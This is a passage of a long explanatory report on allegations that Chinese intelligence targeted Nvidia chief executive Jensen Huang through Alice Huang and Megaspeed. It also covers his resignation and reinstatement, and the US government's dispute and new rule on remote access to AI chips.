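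Alice Huang could be an MSS officer, a career employee working under business cover. Mattis considers this "the most unlikely" possibility. If it were true, he says, the MSS was probably using Megaspeed for its own operations, placed her there, and then saw an opportunity in Jensen Huang.

An American court has tried one such officer, Xu Yanjun, who joined the MSS in 2003 and posed as a representative of Chinese universities. He invited engineers from GE Aviation and other companies to give talks in China, and while hosts took the visitors to dinner, his colleagues copied the computers in their hotel rooms. The FBI had a GE employee lure him to Belgium in 2018, and he was sentenced in the US to 20 years in prison in 2022. Prosecutors could show the jury who Xu worked for, what he was after and how he went about it, but no comparable evidence about Alice Huang is public.

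She could instead be a willing recruit who took direction from the MSS without being on its staff. The MSS might have pointed her towards Jensen Huang, or she might have seen for herself that knowing him would be useful. The Times report of 6 November, which claims that the MSS recruited her, fits this possibility best.

Or the two might have met for ordinary reasons, and the MSS might have asked her for reports only after it learned how close they were. Jensen Huang would still have been a target in that case.

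Tatlow points out that these possibilities differ in who gave her instructions, when that began and what she could have found out. The little that is known about how she met Jensen Huang does not show which is true. The Information reported that they had known each other since at least 2023, and that he had first met her husband, Kang Wei, through the video game industry. This sounds like an ordinary business acquaintance, but the same introduction would also have been useful to a recruit.

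US prosecutors describe the MSS as a central ministry with provincial departments and city bureaus, each able to run its own operations abroad. So even if Alice Huang did report to the MSS, she may have dealt with a local office that made use of a well-connected businesswoman, rather than being part of a plan by China's leaders to gain control over the head of Nvidia.

Desmond Shum, who spent more than two decades in business in China, doubts that Alice Huang was mainly a spy. Shum (2026) suspects in *Alice Huang* that she was a commercial fixer who may also have acted as a "white glove", a Chinese term for someone who fronts for other people's business interests. He bases this on corporate records, court judgments and stock exchange disclosures, which he says link her to a series of deals that used intermediaries and layers of ownership to separate the people named in the documents from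 those whose money was at stake.

Shum's explanation accounts well for Megaspeed's obscure ownership and sudden wealth, but Shum infers it from a pattern and presents it as a suspicion. The two explanations are compatible, because an intelligence agency would want to recruit a fixer who knows Nvidia's chief executive.

### What China could have gained

Chips are the best-documented possible gain from the relationship between the two Huangs. The Information attributes $7.5 billion in shipments to their rapport. If that is correct, the relationship helped Chinese companies get computing power, whether or not anyone diverted the hardware.

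Alibaba wanted computing power, Megaspeed could make money by supplying it, and Nvidia wanted to sell chips, so the MSS was not necessarily behind the purchases. The link to espionage would be stronger if officials showed that the MSS had directed or financed an order, or had used the chips.

CNBC found another connection between Alice Huang and Chinese computing, according to a summary by China Money Network. She held a stake in Shanghai Hexi, an investment firm that bought 27% of a data centre developer in 2021. The developer controlled 50.1% of a company whose key customer was Huawei's cloud business. Shanghai Hexi's indirect share of that company was therefore about 14%, and Alice Huang's was smaller. Shanghai Hexi sold its investment in 2024. CNBC did not establish that the data centre had bought or used Nvidia chips.

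US officials say Beijing received information from Alice Huang. Jensen Huang knows Nvidia's product plans, its customers and how it allocates scarce chips. He also talks regularly to President Trump about export controls, so a source close to him could have learned about US policy as well as about Nvidia. Nobody has said publicly what the information was. It could range from gossip about his travel plans to details of an unreleased chip, so outsiders can't judge the damage.

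The evidence is weakest on whether Alice Huang influenced US policy. Jensen Huang lobbied Trump to loosen restrictions on chip sales to China, and in January 2026 he persuaded Trump to allow sales of more advanced chips in return for 25% of the profits, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). Beijing would have welcomed that lobbying, but NPR reported that it is unknown whether Alice Huang influenced it.

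Nvidia had reason to lobby even without Alice Huang's influence, because China was a huge market and the company had repeatedly redesigned its chips to keep selling there. To show that she influenced the company's lobbying, investigators would need evidence that Jensen Huang argued for something he would not otherwise have wanted, or that he shaped his arguments around what she told him.

### What President Trump was told

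Intelligence officials first briefed Trump about the affair in October 2025, a year before the public learned of it, according to NPR's account of the Times report. The Times reported that he took no action. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales, which were helping to drive the economy and the stock market, and of further complicating trade relations with China.

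The claims about these motives come from unnamed sources in press reports, and they are harder to verify than the briefing. The White House had not answered ABC News' request for comment when ABC published its story. ABC noted that Trump owns shares in Nvidia, which gives him a personal interest in the company's sales, though no one has shown that this affected his decision.

At the time of the briefing, Singapore, which is friendly to the United States, was still holding Alice Huang's passport and was asking the Justice Department and the FBI for help with its inquiry. China Money Network reports that this timing has renewed attention on how the administration handled the matter.

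Although the president did not act, the US had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and counterintelligence officers sometimes prefer to watch a suspected agent instead of confronting her. That would be a reasonable defence of leaving Alice Huang alone for a while, but a weaker defence of letting Jensen Huang stay in regular contact with the president, unless someone had warned him.

Trump later defended Jensen Huang. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that when Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November, Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that there was no evidence Jensen Huang had broken the law and no security risk in his return. This does not contradict the intelligence allegation, because a spy agency can target someone who has broken no law and does not know about it.

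### The replies of Nvidia, Beijing and Alice Huang

An Nvidia spokesperson initially told ABC News that Jensen Huang's interactions with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected" and that "meetings with customers are part of a CEO's job". The company also said it was confident that the government would tell it if any person threatened American industry.

About a week later Jensen Huang admitted the affair to his staff, which made the first statement look incomplete. The remark about government warnings implies that nobody had warned Nvidia about her, even though US investigators had asked the company for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025.

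Nvidia later said that no secrets had been compromised, Tatlow reports. The company can check who opened or copied files, but for private conversations it has to rely largely on its chief executive's memory and candour. When the board reinstated him, a committee of independent directors was still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him through the affair, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026).

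Beijing rejected the allegation, and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the reports "baseless and purely slanderous smears against China". Governments routinely deny spying whether or not they have done it, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

Megaspeed told NPR and other outlets in mid-November that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business". The statement does not address its executives' alleged contacts with the MSS.

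Alice Huang has given no public account of events, including how she met Jensen Huang, what they discussed and whether anyone in the Chinese government ever approached her. She did not respond to ABC News, and Tatlow could not reach her through the messaging service WeChat or through Megaspeed. Her whereabouts were unknown in November. Her silence is not a sign of guilt, since a lawyer would probably advise anyone in her position to say nothing.

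### The foreign-agent investigation

No one is publicly known to face charges over the alleged espionage. Blanche said on 12 November that "of course" the FBI was investigating reports that Alice Huang was working for the Chinese government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*. CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) reported on 6 December that this inquiry is separate from the criminal investigation into chip exports.

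The FBI is considering two laws, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026). The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who act for foreign interests in the United States to register with the government. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general.

Prosecutors can bring a case under either law without proving that anyone stole a secret. Under Section 951, they would have to show that she had agreed to operate under a foreign government's direction or control, so the different meanings of "asset" would matter in court. That section could cover an officer or a recruit who took orders, but perhaps not someone who only answered questions from the MSS. Prosecutors would also need to connect her conduct to the United States, but her best-known meeting with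 Jensen Huang took place in Taipei.

According to Inquisitr, Blanche has said prosecutors have no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else at Nvidia, while the inquiry into Alice Huang continues.

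## Why Jensen Huang resigned

Nvidia gave no reason for Jensen Huang's departure at the time. The explanation that best fits the timing and the company's later statements is that the directors decided he had not been honest with them about his personal relationships. No prosecutor had accused him of a crime when he left, and the board had publicly expressed confidence in him four days earlier.

### The memo and the statement of confidence

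Nvidia's first line, that Jensen Huang had met Alice Huang as an ordinary customer, became hard to maintain after the New York Times report of 6 November on their alleged romance. On Sunday 8 November he emailed the company's staff. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote in the email, which appears in full in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*. He added that there was "no excuse" for what he had done, and told colleagues, directors and shareholders that he had fallen short of his responsibility to them. He also said he was "fully committed to NVIDIA", so he evidently meant to stay.

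He admitted nothing beyond that. He did not name anyone, or say when he had been unfaithful or with how many people. On the spying allegation, he referred only to "national security concerns raised in news reports" and promised to cooperate with an investigation.

Some news reports say he admitted more than the email supports. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In*, writes that he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, but Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang says he was unfaithful as Nvidia opens Megaspeed inquiry* (2026) notes that he named neither her nor Megaspeed.

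He may have told his directors more than he told his staff. According to *Who Is Alice Huang?* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, the Times reported that he had already acknowledged to the board that he had an intimate relationship with her. If that second-hand account is right, the directors probably knew about the relationship when they decided to back him.

Nvidia issued its own statement the same day. It said a committee of independent directors, helped by outside lawyers, would oversee an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. It also said the board had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets, and had "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team". Huang was "committed to continuing to lead NVIDIA", the company said, according to ABC News' *NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO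 amid foreign intelligence target allegations* (2026).

On Tuesday 10 November, Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to carry out the investigation.

### The second relationship and the resignation

The next day, the Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia vice president who reported directly to him, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to fire him, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. The directors met late into the night without announcing a decision.

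Because the two newspaper reports came out on the same day, the directors had probably started to discuss dismissing him before the public heard about the second relationship. The Times would normally have asked Nvidia for comment before publishing, so the directors may have learned of the relationship that way or found out earlier by themselves.

On the morning of Thursday 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, according to the company's securities filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). The two newspaper reports appeared the same day.

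Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance job. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Huang had led Nvidia for 33 years and still owned about 3.6% of its shares when he left, according to Stanciuc. That stake was worth about $140 billion, based on the company's value of roughly $4 trillion.

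The announcement praised his "immeasurable contributions" but did not mention the relationships, the investigation or Megaspeed. It also contained no statement from Huang (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*).

Nvidia called it a resignation, but Huang does not seem to have wanted to leave. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, a commentary by Tian and two Yale colleagues (2026), says that Huang stepped down under pressure from the board. By 17 November he had offered to come back, and Jones had turned him down, saying the board "does not intend to reinstate" him. Boards often let a chief executive resign instead of firing them, and that is probably what happened here.

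### Conduct and candour

The closest thing to an official reason came on 18 November when, according to Tian, Jones told Nvidia's employees that the directors had acted over Huang's personal conduct and a "lack of candor". These are separate complaints, because Huang could have disclosed a relationship with a subordinate at once and still have behaved badly, or hidden a relationship that broke no company rule.

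His alleged conduct would have been a serious problem at most large companies. A chief executive has power over the pay and promotion of the people who report to him, so a relationship with one of them raises doubts about whether she could freely refuse and whether he treats her colleagues fairly. Tian gives several precedents. Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 over a consensual affair that violated its code of conduct, and McDonald's fired Steve Easterbrook over a relationship with an employee. At HP, the complaint that cost Mark Hurd his job in 2010 was more about honesty, because expense reports had hidden his relationship with a contractor.

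Jones's explanation, as Tian reports it, does not include a company rule that Huang broke. The vice president's position makes it reasonable to suspect that he broke one, but Nvidia has not said so in its public announcements.

Tian makes a stronger claim than Jones about Huang's candour, writing that he misled the board about personal relationships, including the one with Alice Huang. Huang has publicly admitted to being unfaithful, but that is not an admission that he deceived the board. It is also unclear what the directors asked him and when.

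Even so, a loss of trust fits the dates well. The directors backed him on Sunday, when they probably knew about Alice Huang, and accepted his resignation on Wednesday, when a second relationship, with a subordinate, became public. If they believed on Sunday that he had told them everything relevant, learning about the subordinate would have made them doubt the rest of his account and wonder what else might come out.

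A loss of trust also helps explain why the board could take Huang back on 23 November. Nvidia said the directors had held a series of discussions and meetings with him and were now satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". Those talks could plausibly settle doubts about whether he had told the truth. His return would be much harder to explain if a relationship with a subordinate had alone disqualified him, because talking could not change whether he had had one.

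There is still reason to be somewhat cautious about Jones's account. He gave it a week after the board accepted the resignation, and it suited Nvidia to blame Huang's private behaviour instead of a possible security failure. The board also regained its trust in him remarkably quickly. At OpenAI in 2023, directors fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid", and a staff revolt brought him back within days. Tian notes that most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman then left the board, whereas the Nvidia directors who had accepted Huang's resignation voted unanimously to reinstate him.

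### The security allegation

The spying allegation does not explain why Huang left when he did. The board expressed confidence in him after the Times had published both of its reports on the allegation. The new information on 11 November was about an Nvidia executive whom the reports did not connect to Chinese intelligence.

The board's investigation is unlikely to have found anything decisive, because Nvidia had announced Kim's hiring only the day before. The government could have warned the directors privately, but there is no public evidence that it did. Lilly reports that President Trump publicly called Huang an "honorable man" and predicted that he would "be in good shape".

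The allegation still mattered because it led Huang to confess and the board to investigate, and without it journalists might not have looked into his other relationships. It also made honesty more important than in an ordinary office affair. Someone who hides a relationship from his employer is easier to blackmail, and a board trying to find out whether a foreign agency targeted its chief executive depends heavily on what he tells it.

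The directors treated security as an obstacle to his return. When they reinstated him, they said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident he posed no national security risk. Nvidia did not disclose who the officials were or what they said.

### Commercial and political damage

The affair was already costing Nvidia's shareholders a lot of money before Huang left. The company was worth about $4.5 trillion on 9 November, according to *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (Newsroom America, 2026). Its value fell below $4 trillion on 12 November, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (Inquisitr, 2026). The shares jumped when he returned, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

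| Date | Change in shares or value | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Down about 3%, or more than 6%, outside market hours | Close on Friday 6 November | Newsroom America, relaying two reports |
| 8 to 12 November | Down roughly $600 billion, before the resignation news | Value when the board announced its investigation | Stanciuc |
| 12 November | Down 12% or 14% at the open, about 4% around midday | Close on 11 November | Inquisitr, relaying NBC News and the Associated Press |
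| 23 November | Up 29% just before the open, about 34% at midday | Close on Friday 20 November | Nolan |

The $600 billion loss is about 13% of the company's value on 9 November. The percentages in the table have different starting points, so they can't meaningfully be added together. The figures for 12 November depend heavily on the time of day, because the shares recovered most of their opening loss by midday. They fell sharply again the following week, along with the shares of other AI companies.

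Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in four days, which put its board under pressure to act. Investors may have been selling because they feared Huang would stay, because they feared he would leave, or because they did not know which would happen. The reaction to his resignation suggests that many feared losing him, so if the directors removed him to support the share price, they misjudged how investors would respond.

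The directors may have wanted to settle the matter quickly to limit longer-term harm to Nvidia. The company was due to report its quarterly results on 17 November, and Huang would have faced questions about spies and affairs on the call with analysts. Customers and governments might also have become warier of a company whose chief executive was under investigation. These concerns would have been sensible, but no director has publicly given them as the reason for Huang's departure.

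Commercial pressure explains Huang's return better than his resignation. According to Nolan, some investors had worried that Nvidia's investments and its support for other AI companies could weaken without him, and many technology founders lobbied for him. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said the board "knew it had no choice but to bring him back". On 23 November the S&P 500 rose 5%. A 34% rise is enough to reverse a fall of about 25%, which gives a rough idea of how much investors valued Huang, although some of the gain may have reflected relief at the government's assurances about security.

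Pressure from the White House also favoured Huang. Trump had defended him before the resignation, and afterwards said he had "convinced" the board to take Huang back. The directors are therefore unlikely to have accepted the resignation to please the administration. They might have worried about lawmakers who wanted tougher export controls, but that would be a weak reason to act on 11 November in particular.

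### What the board is investigating

The board reinstated Huang before its investigation had finished. Nvidia said at the time that the investigation would "proceed to conclusion" and that he would cooperate with it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that Kress went back to being only the finance chief and Jones stayed on as chair.

Nvidia has described the investigation only briefly. In its statement of 8 November, it linked the investigation to reports that Huang was the target of a foreign intelligence effort, and said that the investigation would examine "all available information". That could include how Megaspeed obtained its chips and whether Huang gave Megaspeed special treatment, but Nvidia did not mention either question in the statement, or his relationship with the vice president. Inquisitr describes the investigation more broadly than the board does,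 as one into allegations involving Megaspeed.

YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) questioned the independence of the investigation, which had no published terms at the time. It pointed out that the directors vouched for Huang before they hired Kim, and that Jones sits on the board committees that handle investigations. Neither fact shows that Kim will soften his findings, and as a former prosecutor he has a reputation to protect. But the directors have now said twice, before seeing his findings, that they have no security concerns, so if he finds a problem, he will be telling his clients that they made a serious mistake.

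Tian criticises the board for bringing Huang back before the investigators had finished. In the directors' defence, US officials can see intelligence that a private law firm cannot, so their assurance may be better evidence on espionage than anything Kim could find in Nvidia's files. It would be less useful for judging whether Huang broke company rules or favoured a customer, which are matters for the board.

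On 17 November, while Huang was out of the company, Nvidia announced a permanent board committee on national security and export controls, chaired by the director Suzanne Nora Johnson. The committee will oversee compliance from now on, while Kim investigates what has already happened. It will meet at least quarterly, and Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams will report to it directly. Nvidia is also recruiting a chief compliance officer, a new post that will report to a board committee.

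## How the remote access rule was drafted, delayed and released

By the time Jensen Huang left Nvidia, officials and lawmakers in Washington had been trying to control the renting of AI chips for nearly three years. The Trump administration was already drafting the remote access rule in August 2026, before the first reports about Alice Huang. In November, journalists described a bitter argument inside the administration over export controls, mainly about whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. A listing cuts off one company, whereas the rule covers data centres in general, so evidence that someone delayed the listing doesn't show that they also delayed the rule.

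### Earlier attempts to control remote access

In January 2024, a year before the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department proposed a narrow regulation requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not finished it when President Biden left office. The regulation would probably not have affected Megaspeed, because Megaspeed rented out its own machines in Southeast Asia, not capacity on an American company's cloud.

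Congress took up the underlying legal problem, which was that renting a chip did not count as exporting it. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the transactions that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS could then require a licence before a company in Shanghai used a controlled chip in Malaysia, much as it requires one before a supplier ships the chip to Shanghai.

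The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended without a Senate vote. CM Trade Law reported that the House passed a new version in January 2026. BIS issued its own rule in November without waiting for a new statute. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the 2018 Act as its authority for skipping prior public comment.

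BIS could act without the bill because the rule regulates renting indirectly, by controlling the supply and transfer of chips. As Morrison Foerster explains, a company needs a licence to supply or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, which would be simpler, particularly when the chips are already installed.

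When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement but had not fully worked out what the new system would look like, Morrison Foerster notes. Over the next year, the administration addressed the resulting gap in the rules only piece by piece.

Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap for even BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to close, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). But once BIS had confirmed that suppliers needed a licence to sell to those subsidiaries, renting was the clearest lawful way left for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's best chips abroad.

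### The drafting group of August 2026

The first known report of the rule, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* (August 2026), said that a small group in the administration had been working on it in recent weeks. The article contrasted this with the start of Trump's second term, when the White House announced that it would undo Biden's controls on advanced chips.

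Nobody has publicly named the members of the group. Their names would help establish who wrote the rule, which came into question in November when BIS attributed the text to other parts of the government.

The August report also does not show how much of the final text existed by then. The rule BIS released runs to 132 pages, Johnson reports, and covers much more than renting. Morrison Foerster says the industry generally expected some of the changes but not others. An unexpected change might have come from a separate draft, or officials might have added it in the autumn.

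It is unclear whether anyone delayed the rule after August. Three months is not long for a complicated regulation affecting chip makers, cloud companies and several foreign governments. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls the rule "long-awaited", but the industry had been waiting for a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule since May 2025. The administration was certainly slow over that longer period, though the reports of deliberate stalling mostly concern Megaspeed.

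### The pressure to act against Megaspeed

White House and intelligence officials began pressing the Commerce Department to act against Megaspeed in the autumn of 2025, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the first of two Axios articles on the dispute published on 11 November. The article's sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spent the following year "undoing" other officials' efforts because he feared escalating the trade war with China.

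In May 2026, Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo warning about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Curi and Caputo report that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, drafted it and that Lutnick received it before a trip to China. It is presumably the memo about Alice Huang and Megaspeed that Axios had described a day earlier.

At a later meeting, several senior officials urged Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, to act. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Scoop*, the second Axios article, quotes a source as saying that Lutnick and Kessler "were refusing" (Caputo and Curi, 2026).

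Kessler does not seem to have regarded the decision as his own. When deputies of cabinet members discussed blacklisting Megaspeed, he said the decision was up to Lutnick, according to Axios and the New York Times article *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair* (Swanson and Mickle, 2026). This would have sent the dispute to cabinet level, where Lutnick was the only known opponent of blacklisting the company.

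### The meetings of 5 November

The argument reached a critical point on Thursday 5 November, two days after the midterm elections and a week after the Times published its first report on Alice Huang.

Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room, a secure conference room, according to Axios. Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Swanson and Mickle also report that Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at the White House that day, but the published accounts of Lutnick's answer differ:

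| Account | Lutnick's reported answer |
|---|---|
| Curi and Caputo | He did not know why, and would look into it |
| Caputo and Curi, about three hours later | He appeared to agree, then said quietly that he needed to check with the president |
| Swanson and Mickle | The Commerce Department could now move quickly to restrict Megaspeed |
| Commerce Department | The two secretaries "had no such conversation" |

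Lutnick could have given all three of the reported answers in one meeting, but he sounds evasive in the Axios articles and cooperative in the Times. Many of the sources had only been briefed on the discussion, and some may have wanted to make Lutnick look bad. Curi and Caputo point out that he and Bessent had both wanted to be Treasury secretary during Trump's transition and later clashed over trade policy.

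When Lutnick said he wanted to consult the president, someone in the room proposed doing so that day, and the group went to the Oval Office at around 5pm. Trump called Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with Chinese developers, and Musk supported the officials who wanted to act. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was already doing to the United States what he feared it would do in response.

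According to Caputo and Curi's sources, Trump then said, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to draw up some options and come back, but the others told him the president had already decided. Six days later, one of the sources said nothing had happened.

### What Trump approved

Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action against "suspected diversions of Nvidia chips to China" at least three times, in May, in August and on 5 November. They give the setting and some of the dialogue for 5 November, much less about May, and almost nothing about August beyond the month.

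Trump most likely approved listing Megaspeed, perhaps along with other companies, rather than the remote access rule. Caputo and Curi describe his decision on 5 November as authorising a crackdown on companies suspected of diversion, whereas the rule is aimed less at diversion than at Chinese companies that use chips in places where the chips are allowed. They also say that Bessent asked about controls "particularly on Megaspeed", and they never mention remote access.

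Still, some of their wording is vague enough to cover the rule. They refer several times to "the export controls" without saying which ones, and Lutnick's warning about a trade war would apply at least as well to a rule affecting every large Chinese AI company as to the listing of one Singaporean firm. Trump also gave his approval in August, the same month as the report on the drafting group.

The officials involved are another possible link. Ten days after the Oval Office meeting, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury, and Rubio, as national security adviser, runs the council's staff. Both were reportedly among those who won the argument at that meeting. They may have pursued both measures together, but no published account says that Trump approved the rule there.

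It is also unclear how firm Trump's approvals were. One official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to try to change his mind about the export limit. If Lutnick succeeded, he was not defying the president after that meeting. Blaming Lutnick is convenient for a White House that has to explain why it did not act sooner. Trump had reportedly taken no action after his briefing in October 2025, and Caputo and Curi acknowledge that he is "the ultimate decider".

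### The Commerce Department's side

The department's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, called the account of the confrontation "false". She did not immediately comment on the other claims in the second Axios article, including those about the Oval Office meeting and the three approvals.

Lutnick's reported concern about a trade war was a serious one. A listing can provoke retaliation against American companies, and the administration was generally avoiding new disputes with China. Curi and Caputo found that the Commerce Department had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year, so Megaspeed was not getting unusually lenient treatment, at least in that respect. But Greer, the government's chief trade negotiator, reportedly disagreed with Lutnick about the risk, which weakens Lutnick's argument.

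Lutnick may also have thought that selling chips served American security. Caputo and Curi write that Jensen Huang had largely convinced Lutnick and Trump that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own. Someone who accepted that argument might also accept renting, since customers abroad would still be using Nvidia's products. But the argument was about less powerful chips, and many of Megaspeed's were Blackwells.

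The department's handling of its own inquiry is also in dispute. On 10 November, the Times reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, according to Curi and Caputo. The pause the Justice Department reportedly requested would be much more ordinary, since prosecutors were taking over the case. Both accounts could be true if they describe different moments.

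Some former Commerce officials support the critics. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), they describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. If he did insist on making many decisions himself, that would help explain why Kessler referred the Megaspeed question to him. It could also have slowed the rule, but the former officials' allegations are about enforcement.

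Bessent spoke publicly about the disagreement on Friday 13 November, the day after Huang resigned. He told CNBC that Treasury, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), State and the trade representative's office had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He did not deny the reports of tension with Lutnick and told the interviewer to ask the Commerce Department about its "internal processes".

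Bessent was talking about the Entity List, not the remote access rule. The Commerce Department leads the committee that decides on listings. State, Defense and Energy are members, and the committee consults the Treasury when appropriate, according to Curi and Caputo. So only two of the four bodies that Bessent named normally sit on it. His remark is still the best evidence of the dispute, because he made it publicly and under his own name. It shows that the departments disagreed about Megaspeed for months, regardless of what he and Lutnick said to each other on 5 November.

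### The release of the rule

By 12 November, the rule was nearly ready. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that finalizing the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The department was then facing daily reports that it had protected Megaspeed.

BIS dated its press release Sunday 15 November and wrote that it had released the rule "today". Other sources put the release on Monday. Johnson says BIS announced the rule on 16 November. That afternoon, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of a House committee welcomed a rule issued "today". BIS may have prepared the press release on Sunday and published it on Monday, or posted the rule on its own website a day before the official filing.

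On Monday 16 November, BIS filed the rule for public inspection at the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of regulations. Public inspection lets people read a document before its formal publication. The same day, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The journal published the rule on Thursday 19 November, and it took effect that day.

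BIS issued the remote access rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The agency may revise it afterwards. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. US agencies normally publish a proposal and collect comments before writing the final version, a process that can take many months.

Johnson says the department is "rushing" the rule into place, and cites the American Action Forum, a think tank, as saying that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. But BIS routinely uses them for chip controls, as it did in October 2023, when it extended the controls to more chips and countries, and in January 2025, when it set new checks for chip manufacturers. The form of the November rule is therefore poor evidence of haste, though the timing is better evidence, since BIS was still finalising the rule on Thursday and dated its announcement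 that Sunday.

### The statement of authorship

In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the part of the White House that coordinates foreign and security policy across departments.

BIS usually presents its rules as its own work. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) begins its summary by saying that BIS "is revising" the regulations in response to public requests. When BIS announced a revision of its October 2023 chip rules, it also said that BIS had published the changes, and it opened by calling the aims of the controls "our clear focus". Neither opening credits another department with the text.

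Other departments often influence export controls, and the National Security Council's job includes settling disagreements between them, so it would not be surprising if the White House had told BIS to issue the rule. It is much less common for an agency to announce that it was told to issue a rule and that someone else wrote the text. The Treasury's part is especially odd, because its main tools against foreign companies are financial sanctions, and it does not run the export licensing system.

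Neither the Treasury nor the council can amend the EAR, so the Commerce Department still had to issue the rule. The rule requires new licences in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because Lutnick himself determined, according to Johnson, that they present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. An agency can adopt text that others have drafted, so the statement of authorship does not obviously weaken the rule in law. BIS will have to interpret the rule, decide licence applications and pursue violators, whoever wrote it.

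The claim that the Treasury and the council wrote the rule may not be literally true. Amending many parts of the EAR requires detailed knowledge of chip classifications and existing licence requirements, and BIS has most of that expertise. Officials at the Treasury and the council could have written the main provisions and left BIS to fit them into the regulations. Wiley's summary of the press release says only that BIS issued the rule "at the direction of" the two bodies, not that they wrote it.

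No one is known to have publicly explained how the phrase got into the press release. The Commerce Department may have wanted to distance itself from a rule that Lutnick disliked, so that China, Nvidia or other chip companies would blame someone else. This would fit his reported fear of a trade war. But the department was also under attack for doing too little about Chinese access to chips, and it gave up much of the credit for a rule that could have helped it defend itself.

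The Treasury or the White House might instead have insisted on the credit. Bessent had just said on television that his department wanted tougher action and that Commerce was in the way, so a statement that the Treasury had written the rule would have suited him. BIS may also have been accurately describing an unusual drafting process. The August report that a small group was working on the rule is consistent with that, but the group could also have been inside BIS.

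## What the rule requires and whether it would have covered Megaspeed

If the remote access rule had been in force when Megaspeed was buying chips, its suppliers would have needed a licence to equip data centres that they knew would serve Alibaba. At the time they generally did not need one. Smuggling chips to China was already illegal, and so were unlicensed sales to a company secretly run from China. But the rule also requires a licence for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, whoever the customer is, so even in those cases BIS would have had a chance to examine Megaspeed's orders before the servers left.

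### Supplying data centres that serve Chinese companies

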